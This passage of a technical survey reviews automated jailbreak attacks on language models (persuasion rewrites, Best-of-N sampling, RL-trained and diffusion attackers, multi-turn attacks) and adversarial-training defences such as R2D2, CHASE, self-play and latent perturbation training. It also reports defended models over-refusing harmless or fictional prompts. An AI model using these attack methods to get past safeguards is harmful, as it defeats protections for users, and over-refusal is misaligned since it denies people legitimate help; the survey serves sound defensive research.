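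On Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN succeeded for 61% of requests and GCG for 45%, as measured by a test that looked for stock refusal phrases. AutoDAN took about 12 minutes per request and GCG about 15. The larger difference was in *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. AutoDAN's prompts averaged 54 and GCG's 1,028. A filter that rejects high-perplexity inputs cut GCG's success rate on this model to zero and left AutoDAN's unchanged.

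Much of the attack's success comes from starting with a handwritten jailbreak and using a language model to reword it. On Llama-2, the handwritten jailbreak alone worked for only 2% of requests, while a basic genetic search starting from a plain instruction worked for 27%. Starting the search from the handwritten jailbreak instead raised this to 42%, adding rewording by a language model raised it to 56%, and adding the word-level search raised it to 61%.

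### Rewriting a request to be persuasive

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) used a search space of 40 persuasion techniques from social science, sorted into 13 groups. The techniques include logical appeals, expert endorsement and emotional appeals. Their example of a logical appeal is listing the health risks of smoking to persuade a friend to quit. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 100 to 230 examples to write a *persuasive adversarial prompt* (PAP) from a request and the name of a technique. They needed fine-tuning because aligned models often refused to rewrite the requests.

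When a model refuses, PAP tries another technique instead of revising the prompt. It uses feedback between rounds, when successful prompts from a first scan become training examples for a better rewriter. Within ten tries per request, PAP succeeded more than 92% of the time on Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues counted only replies that the judge gave the highest of five harmfulness ratings. PAIR's 4% on Llama-2 isn't directly comparable because it comes from different requests and a different judge, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the range of styles an attacker can write in matters as much as how it searches.

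### Random variation and repeated sampling

An attacker may succeed just by repeating a weak prompt. Models usually sample their tokens at random, so a prompt that fails once may work the next time. A prompt that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 100 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Likewise, if a judge wrongly marks 1% of refusals as successes, an attack with 100 tries per request will appear to succeed on about 63% of requests even if the target never complies.

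*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced Best-of-N, an attack that submits a request repeatedly, with new random changes each time, until it succeeds or has made N tries. The changes scramble some letters, capitalise others and replace a few characters, but keep the request legible. Failed tries do not influence later ones. Hughes and colleagues ran the attack on 159 HarmBench requests and checked by hand every reply that the judge had flagged. With 10,000 tries, it succeeded for 89% of requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had complied with only 0.6% when asked once in plain wording. With 100 tries, it succeeded for 50% on GPT-4o, at a cost of about $9, and 41% on Claude.

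Changing the text helps much more than resending it. With 500 tries on each of three commercial models, random changes succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as resending the original request. One reason is that an attacker who keeps resending one version may have picked one that never works. Suppose that half of all variations of a request work 2% of the time and the other half never work. An attacker who tries 100 different variations once each succeeds with probability 63%, compared with 43% for one who picks a single variation at random and sends it 100 times.

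When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted prompts that had worked, the prompts worked again only about 20% of the time. If a team stored such prompts and replayed each one once, about four in five would fail even on the same model. This is another reason to distrust static evaluation.

Requests also differ in difficulty, which makes the success rate climb more slowly than the simple formula implies. Let half of the requests have a 1.9% chance per try and the other half 0.1%, so that the average is still 1%. The expected success rate is then 47% after 100 tries instead of 63%, and 82% after 1,000 tries instead of nearly 100%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives the general explanation: the chance that every try has failed shrinks exponentially for any single request, but the average over very unequal requests can follow a power law. Hughes and colleagues fitted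 such a law to their results,

$$-\ln(\mathrm{ASR})=a\,N^{-b}$$

where a and b are constants for each model. From the first 1,000 tries on text, the fit predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that this is a true power law, because the exponent drifts as N grows. Biroli separates the number of variations, N, from the number of replies sampled for each, M. If variation a of request b works with probability p, the success rate is

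$$\mathrm{ASR}(N,M)=\Big\langle\,1-\big[\big\langle(1-p_{b,a})^{M}\big\rangle_{a}\big]^{N}\Big\rangle_{b}$$

where the inner brackets average over variations and the outer ones over requests. A model with five fitted numbers then predicts results at 10,000 variations from no more than 100. Most of Biroli's tests added noise to the embeddings instead of changing characters, so they support the theory better than they support any forecast for Best-of-N itself. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) takes a simpler route to the same end. It assumes that success probabilities across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fits the curve from a few tries per request.

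These forecasts matter to defenders because a 99% refusal rate in a single-attempt test can still mean little protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

In PAIR and TAP, the attacker model itself never changes, so whatever it learns about a target is lost when the conversation ends. Reinforcement learning stores those lessons in its weights. If A is the attacker model with weights θ, p a prompt it writes and R(p) the judge's score for the target's reply, the standard update follows

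$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R(p)]=\mathbb{E}\big[R(p)\,\nabla_\theta \ln A_\theta(p)\big]$$

Training makes the attacker model more likely to produce prompts that score well. It uses gradients only from that model, which the attacker owns. The target and the judge supply only a score, so the target can be a closed system with filters around it.

The main drawback is the number of queries. Jailbreak-R1, an attacker that Guo and colleagues trained in this way in 2025, needs fresh replies from the target for each update, as *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) points out. The attacker may also settle on the first trick that scores well. In *Automatic Dialectic Jailbreak* (2026), Yu, Zhou and colleagues try to prevent this by training a defender model alongside the attacker. The attacker proposes strategies, the defender looks for their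 flaws and proposes countermeasures, and the attacker is rewarded for strategies that still work with the countermeasures in place. In a variant without training, both models read a record of earlier rounds instead.

### Filling in a prompt to fit a response

Most language models write from left to right, so they can estimate which response follows a prompt but not directly which prompt would precede a response. A *masked diffusion* language model learns to fill in hidden tokens at any position, and can work in either direction. Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, use this for an attack they call Inpainting. They fix the response they want, hide the whole prompt and let the model fill it in over several steps, restoring the response at each one. In the ideal case, this draws a prompt x for the response y* from

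$$p(x\mid y^{*})\;\propto\;p(y^{*}\mid x)\,p(x)$$

A prompt is likely to be generated if it is plausible text and the response would plausibly follow it. For a response that opens with a pancake recipe, the prompt might be a plain request for the recipe or a message from a café owner planning a menu.

All of these probabilities come from the diffusion model, so the attacker can write prompts without querying the target. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reports that the method takes almost no compute, and that a few samples are enough if the diffusion model accurately captures which prompts go with the response. But developers have trained the target to depart from ordinary text on such prompts, so it may still refuse a prompt that fits the response well. An attacker can use the target's replies to guide how the diffusion model fills in the prompt, although *Diffusion LLMs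 as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) notes that this adds a lot of computation.

### Indirect Harmfulness Optimization

Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), the method that *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* introduces, starts from Inpainting and trains the diffusion model on what works. Let B be a set of harmful requests, A the attacker model, M the target and h(b, y) the judge's score, between 0 and 1, for reply y to request b. The objective is

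$$\max_\theta\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\;\mathbb{E}_{\,p\sim A_\theta(\cdot\mid b),\;y\sim M(\cdot\mid p)}\big[h(b,y)\big]$$

IHO looks for the attacker whose prompts get the most harmful replies on average, whereas GCG and AutoDAN optimise only the probability that the model begins its reply by agreeing.

IHO approaches this objective indirectly, through *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that developers also use to align models. DPO needs pairs of a better and a worse text. One cycle of IHO runs as follows:

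1. The attacker model writes 15,360 prompts of 32 tokens each for 60 training requests, about 256 per request.
2. The target replies to each prompt, and the StrongREJECT judge scores the replies.
3. For each request, IHO takes the top 3% or so of prompts, about eight, and drops any that score below 0.35. It pairs the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on.
4. DPO updates a small set of added weights in the attacker model until the average score stops improving.

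The improved attacker then writes the prompts for the next of six cycles. A request contributes no pairs until one of its prompts exceeds the threshold, which may happen in a later cycle, once the attacker has learned from easier requests.

For a better prompt p⁺ and a worse prompt p⁻, the DPO loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{A_\theta(p^+)}{A_0(p^+)}-\ln\frac{A_\theta(p^-)}{A_0(p^-)}\right]\right)$$

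Here A₀ is the original model, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β controls how strongly training holds the attacker close to A₀. The main experiments use β = 0.1. Before any update, both ratios are 1, so the loss is ln 2, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the better prompt and halves that of the worse one, the bracket becomes 2 ln 2 and the loss falls to 0.626. The probability of a whole prompt under a diffusion model can't be computed as a simple product, so IHO hides some of the prompt's tokens and adds up the log-probabilities the model gives them.

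DPO can reuse each scored prompt many times, whereas Jailbreak-R1 has to keep querying the target. Even so, six training cycles take more than 92,000 target replies, or roughly 1,500 per training request. The trained attacker then works on new requests without further training. On 40 unseen requests, with 512 tries each, IHO succeeded for 97% of them on Qwen2.5-7B and 80% on Llama-3-8B, compared with 68% and 50% for Inpainting. It also beat every other attack in the same tests on the five defended models, though by a wide margin on only two.

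Because IHO trains against StrongREJECT, some of the gain could come from exploiting that judge. With HarmBench's judge, success rates on Qwen2.5-7B were 97% for IHO and 95% for Inpainting, and both reached 88% on Llama-3-8B. This is a weak check because both rates were already high, leaving little room for improvement, but on these two undefended models the training may have produced faster successes or more harmful responses without making the attack succeed on many more requests. A trained attacker worked well against models about as robust as the one it had trained on, and less well against models that were much more or less robust. Training a PAIR attacker with the same procedure raised its success rate on all but one of the models tested, so the gains don't depend on diffusion.

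### Attacks spread over a conversation

An attacker can also spread a request over several turns, as people who attack models by hand often do. Lian and colleagues describe an attack by Addepalli and colleagues that asks a series of questions, each building on the last answer. Each answer looks harmless alone, but together they gradually shift the context until the model produces something it would have refused at the start. Yu and colleagues' attacker turns each strategy into a series of prompts, feeds them to the target in order and has a judge score the whole conversation. In these attacks, the target's replies become part of the adversarial input, so a stored list of the attacker's messages may not work on a model that answers differently.

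### What each family offers a defender

A defender who trains on an attack's prompts can learn only from what those prompts have in common. The last column of the table lists these common features for each attack, inferred from how the attack works.

| Family | Access to the target | Feedback | Cost | Text produced | What a defence could learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker model (PAIR, TAP) | Text only | Replies and judge's scores | Tens of queries per request | Fluent arguments and role-play | To recognise a harmful goal behind a story or a claim of authority |
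| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | Output probabilities | Probability of an agreeable opening | About 12 minutes per request on one GPU | Variants of handwritten jailbreaks | To resist known jailbreaks in new wording |
| Persuasion (PAP) | Text only | Judge's scores, used between rounds | Up to 10 queries per request, plus fine-tuning | Fluent persuasion | To refuse however well the user argues |
| Random variation (Best-of-N) | Text only | Only whether a try succeeded | 100 to 10,000 queries per request | The request with scrambled characters | To ignore spelling, and to make compliance very rare |
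| Reinforcement learning (Jailbreak-R1) | Text only | Judge's scores | Fresh queries for every update | Usually fluent | To fix the target's current weaknesses, if the attacker keeps training |
| Diffusion (Inpainting) | None while writing prompts | None | A few samples from the attacker's own model | Short prompts that fit the response | To recognise the varied contexts that lead to a harmful answer |
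| Diffusion with preference training (IHO) | Text only | Judge's scores, as pairs of prompts | Over 92,000 queries in training, then up to 512 per request | 32-token prompts of varying fluency | To handle those contexts where the target is weakest |
| Multi-turn conversation | Text only | Each reply | Several queries per attempt | A series of harmless-looking messages | To judge the whole conversation, not just the last message |

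## Turning attack prompts into training data

Once developers have prompts that break a model, they can train the model to refuse them. They can use a fixed collection of prompts or keep searching for new ones as the model changes, and they can draw on one attack family or several. They must also choose what the model should say instead of complying, and how much harmless data to include so that it does not learn to refuse everything. R2D2 (2024) and CHASE (2026) differ greatly in these choices. Since 2025, several groups have also trained attackers and defenders against each other.

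### Fixed or renewed prompts

A fixed collection of attack prompts takes little compute to build, since the developer runs the attack once and reuses the results. According to Mazeika and colleagues, Jain and colleagues tried this in 2023 and reported negative results. One likely reason is that an optimised prompt, such as a GCG suffix, is tuned to one set of weights. A few updates may stop it working, and the model then learns little from it, even if a new search would quickly find a replacement. The min-max formulation requires a new search at every update, which takes a lot of compute. Ge and colleagues compromised by generating new prompts four times during training.

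In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of turning attacks into training data, using the same budget and number of training samples for each. They trained a *guard model*, a classifier that labels prompts safe or unsafe, and not the assistant itself. Their attacker disguises requests using a list of strategies that grows to 200. A guard trained on a fixed set of prompts from the final attacker caught 89.6% of harmful prompts, averaged over nine benchmarks. This rose to 92.5% when the attacker kept the same 200 strategies but generated new prompts against the current guard, and to 95.0% when the strategies also evolved during training.

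Generating new prompts helped, but so did using a variety of strategies. With only 100 strategies, new prompts gave just 90.3%. The benchmarks also consist of stored prompts, so these figures do not measure how well the guards would withstand an adaptive attack.

### R2D2: a pool of unfinished attacks

Mazeika and colleagues' method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), trains a model against GCG. To avoid running GCG from scratch for every training example, it keeps a pool of 180 test cases and improves them a little at a time. Each case is a prompt paired with the agreeable opening that GCG is trying to produce. The algorithm repeats these steps for 500 iterations:

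1. Draw 8 cases at random from the pool.
2. Run 5 GCG steps on each against the current model, starting from the prompt as the last visit left it.
3. Compute an "away" loss and a "toward" loss on the 8 updated prompts, and an ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations.
4. Update the model's weights to reduce the sum of the three losses.
5. After every 50 iterations, reset a random 20% of the pool (36 cases), so that the prompts stay varied.

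For a prompt x with target opening t, the first two losses are

$$L_{\text{away}}=-\ln\big(1-p(t\mid x)\big),\qquad L_{\text{toward}}=-\ln p(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)$$

where t_refusal is a fixed refusal, the same for every case. The away loss works against GCG. In the pancake example, if GCG has raised the probability of the agreeable opening to 0.54, the away loss is −ln 0.46, or about 0.78. At a probability of 0.01 it is only 0.01, so the model gets a strong push only where the attack has made progress. Simply reversing the sign of GCG's loss would not work as well, because the model could keep lowering that loss forever by making an already unlikely opening even less likely.

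With the away loss alone, the model could still say anything else, including an agreement in different words. The toward loss trains it to give a specific response instead. The third loss, computed on a dataset of conversations called UltraChat, preserves the model's general usefulness.

The whole run takes 20,000 GCG steps (500 iterations × 8 cases × 5 steps), the same number as 40 full attacks of 500 steps each. Running a full attack on each of the 8 cases in every iteration would mean 4,000 attacks. Mazeika and colleagues say one GCG prompt takes 20 minutes on an A100 GPU, so those attacks would take more than 1,300 GPU-hours, or about a week on the eight A100s that trained R2D2 in 16 hours.

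The drawback of this saving is that each case is optimised only briefly. The pool starts with 180 cases and nine resets add 324 before the last iteration, so the average case gets only about 40 GCG steps. Attackers can run many more. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) used GCG to get the word "purple" out of models trained never to say it. Some of its searches took 500 steps, and two against adversarially trained models took 2,300 and 3,000.

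R2D2 may have used more compute than its description implies. According to *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), the published code uses 32 adversarial cases and 224 harmless examples per batch. With 32 cases, training would take 80,000 GCG steps in total, equivalent to 160 full attacks. If each step tests the usual 512 candidates, that paper's formula gives about 41 million forward passes through the model, more than 99% of them for the attack.

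R2D2 trains on one attack family and one refusal. It protected the model much better against GCG than against dissimilar attacks such as PAIR and TAP. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that broader robustness may require training on several diverse attacks.

### CHASE: an attacker without templates

To produce varied attacks, *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an attacker model to discover its own ways of rewriting requests. The attacker is Hermes 4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and its target is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its instructions are only to write a concise prompt that keeps the intent of the original request. They include no example jailbreaks or suggested strategies, although the model's original training data probably included text about jailbreaks.

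Both models learn by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several outputs for the same input and learns from how they compare. If output i earns reward Rᵢ, its *advantage* is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. GRPO makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

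The attacker writes eight versions of each of 1,000 harmful requests. Its reward for each version is R = S × I, where both scores range from 0 to 1. The bypass score S is the reply's StrongREJECT score, which is 0 for a refusal and otherwise rises with how specific and convincing the reply is. The intent score I is a judge's rating of how well the reply fulfils the original request. On 100 examples, the judge's ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of three of the paper's authors.

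The product guards against two ways of earning reward without a real jailbreak. In *intent drift*, the rewrite asks for something else, which the target answers without refusing. In *over-sanitisation*, the rewrite is so mild that the answer is useless. The table gives invented scores for a model trained to refuse pancake recipes.

| Reply to the rewrite | Bypass S | Intent I | Average of S and I | Product S × I |
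|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full recipe | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| A detailed history of pancakes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| A remark that pancakes need batter and heat | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

The product gives the history of pancakes 14% of the recipe's reward, whereas an average would give it more than 60%. The protection is incomplete because GRPO compares rewrites only with each other. If the target refuses the other seven rewrites in the group, a reward of 0.09 is still the highest, and GRPO reinforces the rewrite that received it.

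### CHASE: training the defender

Markasserithodi and colleagues collected about 800 rewrites that had worked and added about 800 of the original harmful requests. They then trained the target on both with GRPO, sampling six replies per prompt. The target's reward is 0 for complying and at least 0.55 for refusing. The full reward for a refusal is 0.55 + 0.45Q, where Q ranges from 0 to 1 and measures the refusal's quality, including whether it points the user to safe information.

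This stage gave the model little to learn from. The base model refused none of the collected rewrites, because only successful ones had qualified. When all six replies to a prompt comply, they all get a reward of 0, so none scores above the average and the model learns nothing. Even if a model refuses a particular rewrite 2% of the time, six replies include at least one refusal only about 11% of the time. On the original requests, nearly every reply was already a refusal, so GRPO could only improve the wording. After this stage, the model refused 48% of the rewrites, up from zero.

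The second stage turns these occasional refusals into examples for ordinary fine-tuning, which needs only good replies. The GRPO-trained model answers each rewrite several times with high randomness. A judge discards every reply that complies and picks the best remaining refusal. If no refusals remain, another model writes one. Unlike R2D2's fixed refusal, these refusals respond to the particular request, and most should be close to what the model would say anyway.

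The fine-tuning data also includes refusals of the original requests and helpful answers to harmless prompts from the Alpaca dataset. The paper describes the three components as equal parts, which would make the ratio of harmful to harmless examples 2:1, but it also gives that ratio as 1:1.

Within each cycle, the defender trains on a fixed collection of prompts. Between cycles, the attacker trains against the hardened defender and produces a new collection. Over three cycles, the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 62% and then 76%, but its average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then 0.22. Markasserithodi and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward is working, because the attacker can no longer get past the defender while keeping the original intent. The pattern also closely resembles the over-sanitisation that the product was supposed to prevent. Either way, the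 later collections contain more prompts that avoid a refusal without getting much harmful content, and these may be less useful for training.

### Attackers and defenders trained together

In *self-play*, the attacker and the defender both keep learning, so neither trains for long against an outdated opponent. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a single model for both roles. Their method, Self-RedTeam, starts with 26,000 plain requests, half of them harmful. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the rest go to the defender unchanged. A round with a rewritten request works as follows:

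1. As attacker, the model disguises a harmful request or makes a harmless one look suspicious, without changing what it asks for.
2. As defender, the model replies. Both roles reason privately first, and neither sees the other's reasoning.
3. A judge model labels the prompt as harmful or harmless, the reply as harmful or harmless, and the reply as a refusal or not.
4. Both roles receive rewards, and reinforcement learning updates the weights they share.

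The defender gains or loses h depending on whether its reply is harmless, and f depending on whether it was right to refuse or answer.

| Prompt | Defender's reply | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + f | −h − f |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | h − f | f − h |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −h − f | h + f |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | h + f | −h − f |
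| Harmless | Refusal | h − f | f − h |

The attacker also gets a separate reward if its rewrite keeps a harmful prompt harmful or a harmless one harmless, and a penalty if it doesn't. Both roles also gain or lose reward depending on whether they follow the output format. Because the same weights learn from opposite rewards, Liu and colleagues normalise the advantages separately for each role, which they found critical. They can also fine-tune the model on its own answers to harmless prompts. Self-play without this step cut Qwen2.5-14B's win rate on a test of general helpfulness from 36.9% to 21.0%, but adding it brought the rate to 38.1%.

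They also prove that the defender is safe against every prompt if the game reaches a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the defender gave a harmful reply to some prompt at equilibrium, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to the lowest possible score. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so this can't be an equilibrium. The proof doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. It also assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct and that the attacker can send any prompt, whereas the attacker in training can send only what it has learned to write.

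In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training only the defender on fixed data, using the extra fine-tuning in both cases. On adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, attacks on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 74.2% of the time before training, 50.5% after training only the defender and 37.2% after self-play. On a set of handwritten jailbreaks, the two methods had almost equal attack success rates, at 10.4% and 10.6%. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of self-play, because the defender-only version seems to have used the plain requests without any rewriting. Some of the gap may therefore come from training on adversarial prompts at all, rather than from renewing them.

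OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer test. It trained defenders against three kinds of attacker. Two never learned, though one of them could query the defender and revise its prompts. The third learned through self-play. On held-out tests of direct prompt injection, the defenders trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

Self-play can also stop an attacker from relying on a single tactic. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its prompts used the same tactic, but under self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker could still come to rely on one tactic in self-play against a single defender, and they avoided this by training against many models with different weaknesses.

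Training the final attacker, GPT-Red, took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. GPT-Red trained mainly on prompt injection and less on jailbreaks. An automatic check withheld the reward when an attack altered something a real attacker could not reach. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, but kept some of the strongest for testing.

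It is unclear how long training an attacker and a guardrail against each other remains useful. *FORK* (2026) alternated four updates of an attacker with four of a guardrail, then tested every version of one against every version of the other. The average attack success rate fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the first guardrail update and to 32.7% after the second, so most of the gain came early. Each new attacker did slightly better against the guardrail it had trained on, but with only 65 test cases, some of these gains were a single extra success.

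No attacker in *FORK* was the strongest against every guardrail, which suggests that training only against the latest attacker could let old weaknesses return. *CoER* (2026) includes past opponents in training to prevent this, then fine-tunes the defender, much as CHASE does. Forgetting was less of a problem for Wallace and colleagues, whose later attackers were better against nearly all versions of the defender, old and new.

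### The harmless data

Harmless training examples need to resemble the attacks, or the model can learn to refuse anything that looks like an attack. Qi and colleagues' attacker therefore disguises harmless requests in the same ways as harmful ones. Their guard allowed 80% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests. When trained without the disguised harmless prompts, it allowed 59%, and when trained with no harmless data, 25%. Both of these weaker versions also caught a larger share of harmful prompts, so testing on attacks alone would have made them look better than the full version.

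CHASE drew its harmless training prompts from Alpaca, and all of them were plain requests. Its defender refused none of 100 new Alpaca prompts. But it complied with only 44% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless but sound dangerous, and with only 8% of those set in games or fiction. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the same Llama model complied with 92% of XSTest's safe prompts before any adversarial training. The CHASE attacker had relied heavily on fictional framings, and the defender apparently learned to treat fiction itself as a warning sign.

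An attacker can also supply the difficult harmless prompts, but only if it is rewarded for them. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker gets a higher reward when the defender refuses a harmless request than when it answers. *Peer Pressure* (2026) trains populations of attackers and defenders together, but it rewards its jailbreak attacker only when the defender gives a harmful reply, so the attacker gets no reward for writing harmless prompts that the defender might refuse. To make up for this, the method draws about 30% of its training prompts from an existing set of requests that look harmful but are safe.

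## Training against perturbations inside the model

Nearly all of R2D2's computation goes into GCG, and a full GCG search on a 7B model took Mazeika and colleagues about 20 minutes on an A100 GPU. A standard 500-step run still takes about 11 minutes on a newer H100, based on the roughly 1.3 seconds per step reported in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025). Since 2024, several groups have avoided the search by perturbing the vectors inside the model instead of the text, which takes only a few gradient steps.

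The drawback is that most of these vectors match no real text. The training objective includes an attack only if the attack's inputs lie in 𝒮, the permitted set in the min-max problem. Protection against any other attack depends on robustness generalising to it.

### How much computation perturbations save

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues counted the passes through the model needed to make each adversarial example. R2D2's five GCG steps take 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes, while perturbing the embeddings takes ten of each. On one A100, updating the weights on a batch took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with embedding perturbations, although R2D2's batches were four times as large.

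Over a whole training run, they estimate a saving of at least 299 times. That figure assumes 2,000 iterations of R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500. With 500 iterations, the saving is about 75 times for one version of the new method and 177 times for the other.

The saving in GPU time and money is smaller than the saving in passes, probably because a GPU can evaluate many GCG candidates at once. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MIXAT*, estimate that training a 7B model costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with embedding perturbations.

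### Continuous adversarial training

The method of Xhonneux and colleagues, continuous adversarial training (CAT), adds a small vector δᵢ to the embedding of each of the n tokens in a harmful request x. The permitted set is

$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{CAT}}=\{(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n):\ \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } i\}$$

The inner search takes ten gradient steps towards a perturbation that makes a harmful reply y_h likely. The outer step then updates the weights with the perturbation in place, to make a safe reply y_s more likely and the harmful one less likely:

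$$L_{\text{CAT}}=-\ln p(y_s\mid x+\delta)+\ln p(y_h\mid x+\delta)+L_{\text{retain}}$$

The last term preserves the model's ordinary abilities. Suppose that after a perturbed request for a pancake recipe, the agreeable opening has a probability of 0.54 and the refusal 0.10. The first two terms are then 2.30 and −0.62, and their sum is 1.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.05 and 0.60, the sum falls to −2.48. The sum has no lower limit. R2D2's away loss avoids this problem, but when Xhonneux and colleagues tried it, they could not find a model that was both robust and useful. They kept the unbounded loss and added a cut-off to each term, past which the term's influence on the weights drops to a thousandth.

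A second version, called CAPO, compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the original, p₀:

$$\left(g-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2},\qquad g=\ln\frac{p(y_s\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y_s\mid x)}-\ln\frac{p(y_h\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y_h\mid x)}$$

The loss is lowest when the model's preference for the safe reply has grown by 1/(2β), so training does not increase it further. The frozen copy processes the request without the perturbation, because perturbing both models made training unstable.

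The perturbations are needed. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO on Gemma without them, the model became no more robust. A single large gradient step worked about as well as ten small ones.

Few of the perturbations CAT permits correspond to actual text. The limit ε is 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, depending on the model. Two embeddings of average length that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 times that length apart, so the region around one token will rarely contain another. The perturbations also cannot add tokens. GCG suffixes, role-plays and translations therefore all fall outside the permitted set, and CAT can defend against them only if its training generalises beyond that set.

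Some evidence supports that hope. CAT made all five models more robust on average to attacks in text, although PAIR still often succeeded against two of them. Among Gemma models trained with CAPO, the loss under embedding attacks correlated with the loss under GCG at 0.99. However, the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation was calculated from only four models. Both attacks also use gradients to pursue a target text, so the correlation is weak evidence about attacks like PAIR.

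Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, present WARDEN, a method that gives more weight during training to requests on which the perturbed model does worst. The perturbations are still made in embedding space.

### Latent adversarial training

A language model keeps a running vector for each token, called the *residual stream*, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs this stream partway through the model. Sheshadri and colleagues reasoned that later layers represent text more abstractly. If so, many differently worded attacks might produce similar internal states, and one perturbation could stand in for all of them.

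Their version is *targeted*: the perturbation steers the model towards a particular harmful reply. The attacker and the defender minimise mirror-image losses:

$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\ln p(y_h\mid x,\delta)-\ln\big(1-p(y_s\mid x,\delta)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{defence}}=-\ln p(y_s\mid x,\delta)-\ln\big(1-p(y_h\mid x,\delta)\big)$$

Earlier, untargeted versions of this training used perturbations that only pushed the model away from the desired reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found that these versions did about as well as targeted training against some attacks and much worse against others.

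For jailbreaks, they perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once and limited the size of the perturbation at each layer separately. They perturbed only the positions of the request, because the two losses involve different replies. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a typical schedule of 16 gradient steps to find each perturbation, followed by four weight updates against it.

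LAT trains a model to resist shifts of limited size, at chosen layers, that lead towards the scripted replies. It covers a text attack only if the attack has a similar effect inside the model, which nobody can tell from the attack's wording. The published results also don't isolate the effect of the latent perturbations on every model. On Llama-3-8B, PAIR succeeded for 14.3% of requests after ordinary refusal training and 3.3% after LAT, but the LAT version also included embedding perturbations.

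Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that the perturbations in LAT are too alike. Each search finds one perturbation that leads to one kind of harmful answer, usually direct compliance, whereas real jailbreaks also produce role-play, code and answers in other languages. They instead search for K directions at once. They add each direction to an early layer and measure the average shift cₖ it causes at a later layer over a batch of harmful requests. They choose the directions to maximise the *nuclear norm* (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix C = [c₁, …, c_K].

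The nuclear norm objective rewards shifts that are both large and different from one another. Two shifts of length 1 in the same direction give a nuclear norm of √2, or about 1.41, while two at right angles give 2. However, the objective does not measure harm, so some of the shifts may only make the model incoherent.

### Circuit breakers

CAT and LAT train a model to refuse while under attack. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, instead change the internal vectors that accompany harmful text, so that the model can no longer continue it properly. Their training involves no attacker and does not use refusal as the target. Under attack, the resulting model may begin a harmful answer and then produce meaningless text.

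Training compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. Let h be a vector inside the frozen copy and h′ the corresponding vector in the model being trained. The subscript s marks harmful text and r marks text on which the model should stay the same. The loss is

$$L=c_s\max\!\big(0,\cos(h_s,h'_s)\big)+c_r\,\lVert h_r-h'_r\rVert_2$$

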